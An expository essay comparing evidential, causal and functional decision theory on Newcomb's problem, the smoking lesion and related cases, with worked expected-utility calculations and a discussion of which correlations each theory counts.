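# Functional and Evidential Decision Theory on Correlations That Bypass the Agent's Decision Procedure

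## Three decision theories and the case that divides them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when she is unsure how they will turn out. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about how to calculate it. An act can be correlated with an outcome without causing it, as carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain. Evidential decision theorists include such correlations in the calculation and causal decision theorists leave them out, a dispute that dates from the 1970s. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third theory, under which only some of these correlations count. Two thought experiments show how the theories differ, one about a predictor and two boxes, the other about a smoker who may have a lesion.

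### Evidence and intervention

To find an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she wants it) by the probability she gives that outcome, then adds up the products. The probabilities must reflect the act being evaluated. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she would rather have had some fun, and that she should therefore not study. She overlooks that studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she did not, while a fail is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she did not. She puts her chance of passing at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6,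 so she should study.

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 are conditional probabilities. The probability of passing given studying, P(pass | study), is the probability that she both studies and passes divided by the probability that she studies. It is undefined if she is certain not to study, which causes evidential decision theorists some trouble. We can picture 0.9 as the share who pass among students like her who study. Conditional probabilities measure evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss because the coin may well be biased toward heads, but the first toss has no effect on the second.

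In a changed version of the student's story, she sat the exam last week and is waiting for the result. Students with a gift for the subject mostly passed, and they also tend to keep studying afterwards. Nine in ten of those who keep studying passed, compared with two in ten of those who stop. If her utilities are as before, every number in the calculation is the same, and studying still has the higher expected utility, 0.1 against −0.6, even though it can no longer affect her result.

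The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses an operator, do(·), to mark this difference. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains how it works. A causal model has one equation for each variable it explains, which gives that variable's value in terms of its causes. In the second story, a gift for the subject, along with luck, determines both whether the student goes on studying and whether she passed. To calculate P(pass | do(study)), one deletes the equation for studying, sets its value to "yes", and recalculates the variables that studying affects. Studying does not affect the exam result, so her chance of having passed stays at its overall level, which is 0.55 if half of the students go on studying. Using 0.55 for both acts, studying has an expected utility of −3.05 and stopping has 1.85, so she should stop.

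In the first story, where the exam was still to come and nothing else linked studying to passing, intervening gives the same 0.9 and 0.2 as conditioning. Sjölander explains that, generally, conditioning compares people who actually study with those who do not, whereas intervening compares a world in which everyone studies with one in which no one does.

### Three rules

Let V stand for the value of the outcome, E for its expectation, and ACT for what the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares write each of the three theories as an instruction to pick the act *a* that makes a certain quantity as large as possible:

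- Evidential decision theory (EDT): E(V | ACT = a)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): E(V | do(ACT = a))
- Functional decision theory (FDT): E(V | do(the decision procedure's output = a))

EDT is the oldest of the three. In the standard form Richard Jeffrey gave it in 1965, an agent should perform the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. Stalnaker (1980) objected to this in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972, and replaced the probability of a state given the act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. When an act is merely a sign of something good, he wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it, since the agent would be changing the evidence but not the facts.

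Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed this suggestion and made it widely known. They kept both quantities, using "value" for how welcome the news of an act would be and "utility" for how well the act would serve the agent's ends. They held that a rational agent maximises utility. Brian Skyrms (1980) and David Lewis (1981) reached nearly the same rule in a different way. They divided the possibilities according to what the agent cannot influence, evaluated the act in each division, and averaged the results using weights that stay the same whichever act she considers. Lewis objected that the older theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Yudkowsky and Soares state CDT with Pearl's operator because it is easy to formalise, but their argument would work equally well with any other version that agrees about what the act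 does not influence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule, functional decision theory, also relies on the idea of a decision procedure, the function that takes an agent's beliefs, preferences and observations and returns an act. They illustrate it with two calculators of different makes, on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other shows 7336 too, barring a fault in either machine. The calculators agree because they compute the same sum, which has only one answer, and no signal passes between them.

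On this picture, an agent's decision procedure is like the sum, and her act is like the number on one of the displays. Someone else may have worked out the same sum, such as a twin who reasons exactly as she does or a predictor with a good model of her thinking. A follower of CDT asks what would happen if her own display showed something else. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if the sum came out differently, which would change every display that depends on it, including her own. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between display and sum subjunctive dependence.

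The question requires supposing something logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 coming to 3159, because a fixed function has only one value for a given input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no one has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. They avoid the difficulty by giving the agent a diagram of what depends on her procedure, much as Pearl's method presupposes a diagram of what causes what. Their formula is therefore only as good as the diagram, and they say that working out how to draw it from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

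The three theories agree about most choices. If everything that correlates with an act is an effect of the act, as in the student's first story, the three quantities are equal. The theories can disagree only if the act correlates with something important that it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The most famous such case came from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has already predicted what the agent will do. Before leaving, she put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

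Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states the story's assumptions. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. No one can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent then has plenty of time to think and to change her mind, and she cares only about how much money she gets. The timing matters because deliberation before the prediction could influence it, and then a causal decision theorist too would have reason to attend to the predictor.

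An evidential decision theorist calculates expected utility from the predictor's record. Given that she takes only box B, the chance that it is full is 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected utility of $990,000 if each dollar counts equally. Given that she takes both boxes, the chance is 0.01, so two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal relies on this low threshold when he argues that people could stage a Newcomb problem today by exploiting ordinary statistical patterns.

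A causal decision theorist points out that box B is already full or already empty. Intervening on her act does not change the probability *p* that it is full, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. She therefore takes both boxes. She expects to find box B empty, since a good predictor will have foreseen this argument, but she denies that her choice caused it to be empty.

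A functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of her decision procedure, which comes before the act. If she supposes that the procedure returns "one box", the predictor, who modelled it, has probably filled box B. If she supposes that it returns "two boxes", the predictor has probably left the box empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same as the evidentialist's, so she too takes one box. She need not believe that any influence travels back in time, because in her view the act and the prediction both result from the same computation.

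Neal observes that philosophers have not reached a consensus on which choice is right after fifty-seven years. He recommends taking both boxes in every version that people could carry out today.

### The smoking lesion

The second case comes from the tobacco companies' claim that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. They promoted this idea in the 1950s, as evidence mounted that smokers had far more cancer than non-smokers. Smoking does cause cancer, but philosophers found the companies' explanation useful as a hypothetical. Stalnaker's letter already describes a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks this explanation is as likely as the ordinary one, and Skyrms established the case in the literature in 1980.

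In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is deciding whether to smoke. In her imaginary world, smoking correlates with a deadly lung cancer but doesn't cause it. The correlation is entirely due to an arterial lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them the cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth the equivalent of $1,000,000.

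The evidentialist reasons as in the case of the boxes. Learning that she had smoked would be a sign that she had the lesion, and she would pay far more than $1,000 to avoid that news, so she refrains. (Some evidentialists reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has whatever evidence smoking could give her, and may as well smoke.) The causal decision theorist also reasons as before. Her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and smoking adds $1,000 either way, so she smokes.

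The functional decision theorist now sides with the causal decision theorist and smokes. She asks what would differ if her decision procedure returned "refrain" instead of "smoke", and finds that whether she gets cancer would not change. The lesion contains no model of her, and the cancer does not develop through any prediction of her decision.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
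| EDT | takes box B only | refrains |
| CDT | takes both boxes | smokes |
| FDT | takes box B only | smokes |

Yudkowsky and Soares value the combination in the last row because a person who one-boxes and smokes would, on average, do better over the two problems than a person who follows either of the older theories. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both. In each problem, a process that the act does not affect settles whether the agent gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a certain thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares show that if the lesion replaces a disposition to take both boxes, cancer replaces the prediction, and death replaces the empty box, an evidential decision theorist can use the same probability table for both problems. A causal decision theorist can also reuse her causal diagram with new labels. Only the functional decision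 theorist needs a new diagram, because the one for Newcomb's problem has a line from her decision procedure to the predictor's guess, while the one for the smoking lesion has no line from the procedure to the cancer.

Her case for treating the two problems differently depends entirely on that line. In both problems, her act is strong evidence of whether she will get the million but has no effect on whether she gets it, so she needs a reason to count one correlation and not the other.

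## Which correlations functional decision theory keeps

Functional decision theory keeps correlations that arise from subjunctive dependence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define in terms of computation. When two physical systems compute the same function, as two calculators on opposite sides of the globe can, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who worked out arithmetic for themselves. The displays would still match, even though the calculators have no shared history to explain it. They use this example because any two calculators on Earth result from many of the same historical events, and this common cause might seem to explain why their displays match.

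Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, to show what counts as subjunctive dependence. A scribe watches the Paris calculator and writes down its result. The display causes her to write what she does, and she would have written something else if it had shown something else, so what she writes also subjunctively depends on it. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. Both calculators also happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other.

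A fault in one calculator, or a mistake in a predictor's model of the agent, weakens the dependence without removing it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the predictor does not need a model of the agent. In one of their cases, Death looks up the agent's name in an appointment book and goes to the place listed, knowing nothing about how she thinks. But if the book is reliable, they say, its entry depends on what her decision procedure returns.

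However, a good record does not guarantee dependence. Levinstein and Soares also describe a predictor who relies only on eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes here, because her eyes would be blue whatever her procedure returned. The appointment book and the eye-colour predictor could have equally good records, but they differ in what would have happened if the agent's procedure had returned something else.

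### Setting the procedure's output

A prisoner's dilemma from Topper (2020), *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, illustrates how FDT uses this idea. Two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 7 units of utility, and if both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, she gets 10 and the other gets 1. The players are "twins", meaning that they run the same decision procedure on the same problem, and both know this.

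The agent's diagram has nodes for her procedure's output, her own act, her twin's act and her payoff. Arrows run from the output to both acts, and from both acts to the payoff. To evaluate cooperating, she sets the output node to "cooperate", ignoring whatever might normally have determined it, and recalculates everything downstream. Both acts become "cooperate" and her payoff is 7. Anything that isn't downstream, such as the weather or the rules of the game, keeps the probability she already gave it. She does the same for "defect", gets a payoff of 4, and so cooperates.

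A follower of CDT intervenes one step further down, on her own act. Her act does not causally affect her twin's, so the probability *p* she gave to her twin cooperating stays the same. Cooperating is worth 7*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 6*p*, and defecting is worth 10*p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*. Defecting is better by 3 whatever *p* is, so both twins defect and get 4 each. Levinstein and Soares sum up the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

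An agent who follows FDT doesn't always cooperate. Topper points out that if the opponent doesn't share the agent's decision procedure, the arrow from that procedure to the opponent's act disappears, and the agent defects, as a follower of CDT would.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) distinguish FDT from CDT in two ways. The agent chooses the rule she will follow instead of a single act, and she uses a logical notion of causality instead of a physical one. A CDT agent who made only the first change would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because her rule has an ordinary causal influence on the prediction. She would still defect against a twin with identical source code, because changing the physical result of compiling the code on her own machine would not change the result on her twin's. To cooperate, she also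 needs the logical notion of causality, on which choosing her rule means the code compiles differently wherever it runs.

Followers of EDT condition on the act rather than intervening on anything, so they also revise their beliefs about what led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person picked up the $1 bill, we may conclude that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if a person who took the $100 bill had taken the $1 bill instead, with everything else unchanged, she would have been $99 poorer.

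The extra revision doesn't change the answer in the twins' game. The evidentialist takes her own cooperation as a sign of her twin's, so she also values cooperating at 7 and defecting at 4. Now suppose a gene inclines some people to trust others and gives many of them an illness that lowers their utility by 10. Of those who cooperate in such games, 60% later fall ill, compared with 10% of those who defect. An evidentialist with no other evidence about her genes then values cooperating at 7 − 0.6 × 10 = 1 and defecting at 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3, so she defects.

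The follower of FDT still sets the output of her procedure. Her twin's act changes with that output but the illness does not, so she subtracts the same amount, ten times her overall chance of illness, from both options. Cooperating remains better by 3. She keeps the correlation with her twin's act and discards the correlation with the illness, although her act causes neither.

### Six sources of correlation

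The gene and the twin illustrate two of at least six ways an act can become correlated with an outcome. The table shows which of these correlations a follower of each theory counts when deciding. The EDT column assumes she has no other evidence that would make her act uninformative about the outcome.

| Source of the correlation | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes the outcome | counts | counts | counts |
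| The outcome depends on another computation of the procedure | counts | ignores | counts |
| A common cause shapes the agent's desires | counts | ignores | ignores |
| A common cause moves her body and overrides the procedure | counts | ignores | ignores |
| A common cause determines which procedure she has | counts | ignores | disputed |
| Coincidence or selection | counts | ignores | ignores |

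No one disputes that an act's effects matter. A follower of FDT counts them because her act depends on the output of her decision procedure and the effects depend on her act, much as the scribe's note depends on the calculator.

The twin and the predictor who models the agent both compute the same procedure she does. In these cases, the strength of the dependence matters as well as its existence. Sjölander models Newcomb's problem with a variable for the agent's decision theory and an arrow from it to the prediction. The arrow applies, for instance, when the predictor can observe things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. Age and sex come before a person's decision theory, so there would be no reason to draw the arrow if the predictor knew only those.

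Sjölander then asks how much more often the predictor would expect two-boxing if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, followers of CDT earn more on average only if the difference is below 0.001. A very slight dependence of the forecast on the theory is therefore enough to make one-boxing more profitable. If the forecasts would have been the same under either theory, even an excellent predictor gives no such reason to one-box.

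The lesion that makes people love smoking is a common cause that shapes desires, which are among the inputs to a decision procedure. The lesion can affect which inputs a person has, but it does not change what the function returns for any given inputs. The lesion would also be the same if the function returned something else.

A cause can also bypass the agent's deliberation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cosmic ray that strikes an agent's brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If the ray also injures her, then acting out of character is a sign of injury. But her procedure did not produce the act, and a different output would not have stopped the ray. Levinstein and Soares add that a follower of FDT should discount the benefits of any output by the chance that something else is controlling her body, because her decision makes no difference when that happens.

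The case is less clear when something, such as a gene, determines which decision procedure a person has. Levinstein and Soares hold that a lesion can't be upstream of the output node, because a fixed function returns the same value for the same inputs whatever happens in anyone's brain. They think the lesion can only affect whether the person's brain runs that function. Sjölander's framework, however, allows an arrow from the lesion to the variable for the agent's decision theory. It is disputed whether a follower of FDT should then treat her own output as evidence about the lesion.

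The two calculators are both pink by coincidence. Selection is a less obvious case, because it can make two unrelated facts go together reliably. In a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an honest and accurate predictor knows whether a woman's house has termites. The predictor writes to her only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Among people who receive such a letter, everyone who pays has a termite-free house. A woman who follows FDT still does not pay, because her decision procedure's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

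A correlation between an act and an outcome is a bypassing correlation if it arises neither because the act causes the outcome nor because the outcome depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Shared causes of desire, overrides, coincidence and selection all produce bypassing correlations, which followers of FDT disregard.

FDT sometimes gives weight to a dependence that EDT ignores, although the table might suggest that it only keeps some of the correlations EDT counts. Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and that the predictor filled box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees $1,000,000 in box B. An evidentialist already knows what the boxes contain, so her act can no longer be evidence about their contents, and she takes both boxes. A follower of CDT does the same.

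A follower of FDT considers what her procedure returns when she sees a full box. If it returns "one box", she has a 99% chance of finding the million and a 1% chance of finding box B empty, in which case she takes the $1,000, so her expected payoff is $990,010. If it returns "two boxes", her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this may look strange, but reply that people with this disposition usually find the box full. MacDermott and colleagues attribute the verdict to a separate feature of FDT, which is that the agent evaluates her procedure without first conditioning on what she has observed. A causal theorist who adopted that feature would also take one box here.

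The three theories agree when the first row of the table accounts for every correlation between the act and anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception, the correlation between the act and the procedure's output. The agent's act is then evidence about her procedure, but the procedure affects things only through the act, so this evidence does not change any expected utility.

Topper gives a weaker condition that covers only FDT and CDT. The two agree if the act is the only variable that depends directly on the procedure. The smoking lesion meets this condition. Neither condition is necessary for the theories to agree. For example, in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right only half the time, followers of all three theories take both boxes.

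### Where the diagram comes from

All these verdicts depend on the agent having a diagram with the correct arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred a general operation for working out what else would change if a given logical statement were true. They could not define one, so they give the agent the diagram instead. They add that it is unclear whether anyone could construct such a diagram satisfactorily within Pearl's framework.

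Followers of EDT and CDT know, at least in principle, how to learn what they need to apply their theories. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a follower of EDT can observe similar agents facing the same decision and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. A follower of CDT can randomly assign acts to such agents and compare the results, provided that no predictor could have foreseen the assignments. A follower of FDT needs to know what would happen if a function returned a different output from the one it does return, which no experimenter can arrange. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that no one can yet say how she could learn this, even in principle. Topper likewise calls the lack of a method for detecting these dependencies in raw data the biggest open problem in FDT.

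Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether the agent could avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different procedure, rather than if her own procedure returned a different act. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem modelled her actual procedure. To keep the prediction in line with her act, she would have to suppose that every model of that procedure behaved like the alternative one, which brings back the original difficulty.

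Levinstein and Soares regard the difficulty of working out what depends on an agent's decision procedure as technical, and point out that people already cope with it. Mathematicians reason about unproved claims without trouble, although either the claim or its denial must be impossible. People can often tell when someone is trying to predict them, and can think about how their choices bear on the prediction. Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can also infer some of the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. That may help her rule out arrows in her diagram, since a predictor whose guesses are unrelated to what people do gives her no reason to draw one. It does not help with the contrast that matters most here, between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, because the two share a probability table. To draw an arrow in one diagram and omit it from the other, she must rely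 on what she knows about predictors and lesions.

That knowledge may be enough for a lesion or an exact twin, but other cases allow more than one diagram. In a 2007 case from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them but would much rather live, and she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Levinstein and Soares suggest that being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. On that view, an arrow runs from her procedure's output to her being a psychopath, and she refrains. They acknowledge that psychopathy might instead influence her behaviour without passing through her reasoning. In that case there is no such arrow, and she should press the button if she thought it unlikely enough beforehand that she was a psychopath.

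Levinstein and Soares also give a more general version of the formula for an agent who is unsure which diagram is correct. She gives each diagram a probability, calculates the expected utility of her options under each, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose she faces a Newcomb predictor with a 99% record and does not know whether it models her reasoning or looks at her eye colour. If it models her reasoning, taking one box is better by $979,000. If it goes by eye colour, taking one box is worse by $1,000. She should therefore take one box if she thinks the probability that it models her reasoning is more than about 0.1%. The payoffs and probabilities in the smoking lesion are the same, so she should smoke only if she is about 99.9% sure that her cancer does not depend on her procedure's output.

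## The smoking lesion calculated under both theories

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, an agent who smokes and escapes cancer gets $1,001,000, and one who refrains and escapes it gets $1,000,000. An agent who dies of cancer gets $1,000 if she smoked and nothing if she refrained. The cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it.

A follower of EDT also needs to know how good a sign of the lesion smoking is. Yudkowsky and Soares make it a perfect sign in their model, so that everyone who smokes has the lesion and no one who refrains does. Her expected utilities are then:

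- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000
- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She refrains, and by her reckoning she is better off by $979,000. These are also her figures for two-boxing and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print the larger one as $999,000, but 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000.)

The evidentialist would refrain even if the correlation between smoking and the lesion were much weaker. Suppose a fraction *s* of smokers and a fraction *r* of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker's chance of cancer is 0.01 + 0.98*s* and a non-smoker's is 0.01 + 0.98*r*. Refraining therefore improves her expected utility by 0.98 × (*s* − *r*) × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she refrains whenever *s* exceeds *r* by more than about 0.001. For example, she would give up smoking if 30% of smokers and 29.8% of non-smokers had the lesion.

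A follower of CDT uses the same probability *p* of having the lesion for both acts. She values refraining at *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000 and smoking at $1,000 more.

The match between the evidentialist's figures in the two problems comes from the change of labels that lets her use one model for both, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gibbard and Harper. In full, it runs:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
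|---|---|
| Disposed to take both boxes, or one | Has the lesion, or lacks it |
| Prediction matches the disposition (99%), or does not | Health matches the lesion's presence or absence (99%), or does not |
| Predictor expects two boxes, or one | Agent develops cancer, or does not |
| Box B is empty, or full | Agent dies, or lives |
| Takes both boxes, or one | Smokes, or refrains |

Every probability and payoff stays the same. The evidentialist's model contains only the likelihood of each combination of facts and its value to her, and the link between her act and her disposition represents only what she would infer about one from the other. The label in the row about matching is awkward, though this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares rename an accurate prediction "unlucky", which suits a person with the lesion who gets cancer, but by the same rule a person without the lesion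 is "unlucky" when she stays healthy.

The shared model does not specify the agent's prior probability that she will refrain from smoking. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same verdict. At 0, her probability of cancer given that she refrains would be undefined, and smoking would be the only act left for her to consider.

### Two procedures and one body

A follower of FDT needs a new diagram for the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares put two decision procedures in it because people with the lesion and people without it reason from different preferences. The procedures' utility functions differ only in the value they assign to smoking, which is $1,000 in one and −$1 in the other. Since the agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion, she cannot tell which procedure she is running.

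In her diagram, arrows run to her act from the lesion and from the output of each of the two procedures. Her act is the output of the smoking-loving procedure if she has the lesion and of the other procedure if she doesn't. Her cancer depends on the lesion and on chance. No arrow runs from either output to the lesion or to the cancer.

Suppose she has the lesion but doesn't know it, so she reasons with the smoking-loving procedure. She evaluates "smoke" by setting that procedure's output to "smoke" and recalculating everything downstream. Her probability that she has the lesion is still *p*, because the lesion isn't downstream. Let *q* be her probability that the other procedure would return "smoke".

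With probability *p* she has the lesion. Her 1% chance of escaping cancer is then worth $10,000, and because the output she is setting controls her body, returning "smoke" adds $1,000. With probability 1 − *p* she lacks the lesion. Her 99% chance of escaping cancer is then worth $990,000, and the other procedure controls her body, so she gets the pleasure of smoking with probability *q* whatever this procedure returns. Her expected utilities are:

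- Smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- Refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

All the terms but one cancel, and smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0, smoking is worth $696,300 and refraining $696,000. The advantage is smaller than the causal decision theorist's $1,000 because she sets the act itself, however it comes about, while the follower of FDT sets an output that moves her body only if she has the lesion. Smoking is better for any *p* above zero.

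By the same method, an agent without the lesion, reasoning with the other utility function, finds that returning "smoke" costs her (1 − *p*) × $1, so she refrains and the correct value of *q* is 0. In a population of FDT followers, then, everyone with the lesion smokes and everyone without it refrains, so smoking is a perfect sign of the lesion, as in the evidentialist's model. An FDT follower who found herself smoking could conclude that she would probably die of cancer. But she gives this evidence no weight while deciding, because a different output would not have removed the lesion.

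### What Yudkowsky and Soares concede

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1984 that stating the problem fully and formally shows how contrived it is, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. In the calculation above, the agent values the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 but doesn't know that she does. If she knew, she could infer that she had the lesion. An evidentialist who knew this would also smoke, since smoking would be worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000.

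Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the problem on the evidentialist's behalf. If she lives among people who all follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. The probabilities in her model can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and does not know that they do. They write that her probabilities mislead her. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only because of its historical importance, and advise philosophers to abandon it for dilemmas without these defects.

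These admissions don't change FDT's verdict, but they weaken the smoking lesion as an argument against EDT. The agent who one-boxes and smokes still does better than the evidentialist across the two problems, but only if the evidentialist doesn't know her own desires and is wrong about whom the statistics describe.

### Whose statistics

An agent's reference class is the group of people whose recorded behaviour she takes as evidence about herself. In the smoking lesion, the evidentialist puts herself in the same class as the smokers and non-smokers in the medical records, but it isn't obvious that she should.

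The online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, which defends evidential reasoning, separates the question of how accurately a study describes its participants from the question of how well those participants represent someone who acts knowing the study's findings. Most of the difficulty lies in the second question, which the essay addresses by considering what the participants knew.

Suppose the people in the records had never heard that a gene links the act to the disease. Some of them performed the act because the gene inclined them to, but none abstained to get better news about their genes. If an agent does abstain for that reason, and her reason is unrelated to whether she carries the gene, then it screens off her act from the gene. Once she knows her reason, learning that she abstained no longer changes the probability that she is a carrier.

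The essay compares her to a patient who is waiting for biopsy results and gives the clinic a false address. Not receiving a letter would ordinarily be a mildly good sign, but it is no evidence either way when the patient has arranged not to receive one.

Suppose the people in the study knew everything the agent knows and reasoned about it as she does, yet carriers still performed the act far more often. Her reasoning is then another instance of the reasoning that accompanied the gene in the past, so it does not screen off the correlation between the gene and the act. The essay concludes that she should abstain. In intermediate cases, where people had heard family rumours of a link or guessed why the researchers were interested, it allows that the statistics bear on her act to some degree.

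Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of the smoking lesion problem, in which Susan believes that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Ahmed observes that such a lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they knew of the connection. On that reading, many people in the records had never heard of the connection, and Susan differs from them in the relevant respect because she has. Neal replies that one can equally well imagine a world in which everyone knows of the connection and wants to smoke, in which case the lesion must affect how people decide.

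Doubts about the reference class change an evidentialist's choice only if they are very strong. Suppose she gives probability *w* to the hypothesis that the statistics apply to her, and that her act tells her nothing about whether they do. The stakes are the same as with the predictor who might go by eye colour, so she should smoke only if *w* is below about 0.1%. Even if she is 99% sure that the records describe people quite unlike her, she still refrains, because the expected value of refraining is $8,800 higher. An argument for smoking on these grounds therefore has to establish that the screening off is almost complete.

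Other people's records matter less to the follower of FDT. They help her estimate *p*, but her verdict is the same for any *p* above zero, though she does have to get the diagram right.

### Variants of the case

Several other stories share the structure of the smoking lesion but differ in how the common cause works and how much the agent can know about it. Neal traces the medical ones back to Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem. Nozick imagined a person deciding whether to go to graduate school who may carry a gene that causes both a terrible illness in midlife and a liking for academic work. Unlike the smoker, this person has no reason to be ignorant of his own preferences, and preferring academic life should be about as strong a sign of the gene as choosing it. If he already knows that he would like to be an academic, choosing another career gives him little reassurance that he lacks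 the gene.

Gibbard and Harper's version replaces the gene with a character trait. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), an early statement of the ideas behind FDT, retells it. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often send for other people's spouses and often lose their thrones to revolts. Their sneaky and ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not the affairs. An evidential decision theorist in Solomon's position leaves the woman alone, since sending for her would be a sign that he has this bearing, while a causal decision theorist sends for her.

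Yudkowsky avoids this version because in real life no one would say that a king's affairs have nothing to do with his overthrow. He avoids smoking for a similar reason, since smoking does cause cancer and people often answer a logical puzzle with what they already believe about its subject. The version with the king is also harder to use as a test of FDT. A man's bearing is more closely tied to his conduct than a lesion in his arteries is, so it is less clear that his bearing is independent of how he decides.

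His replacement involves chewing gum. One study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Another finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has CGTA | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks CGTA | 8% | 11% |

Gum protects people whether or not they carry the gene. The researchers find that saliva from chewing kills the bacteria responsible, and they suggest that natural selection gave carriers a taste for gum because they need it most. The two studies are slightly inconsistent, because death rates of 89% for chewers with the gene and 8% for chewers without it can't average to 90%, and rates of 99% and 11% for non-chewers can't average to 10%. Changing the overall death rates to about 85% for chewers and 15% for non-chewers makes the studies consistent,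 if 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene.

An evidentialist who knows nothing else about her genes sees an 85% chance of death if she chews gum and a 15% chance if she doesn't, so she doesn't chew. Followers of CDT and FDT hold fixed the chance of having the gene. If that chance is one half, chewing gives them a 48.5% chance of death and not chewing gives them 55%, so they chew. In the smoking lesion, the evidentialist gave up a pleasure to get better news, but here she gives up a medicine, which makes her more likely to die. Her best defence is the one about reference classes. The people in the first study decided whether to chew gum before anyone had published the figures, so none of them can have avoided it because of what chewing would reveal.

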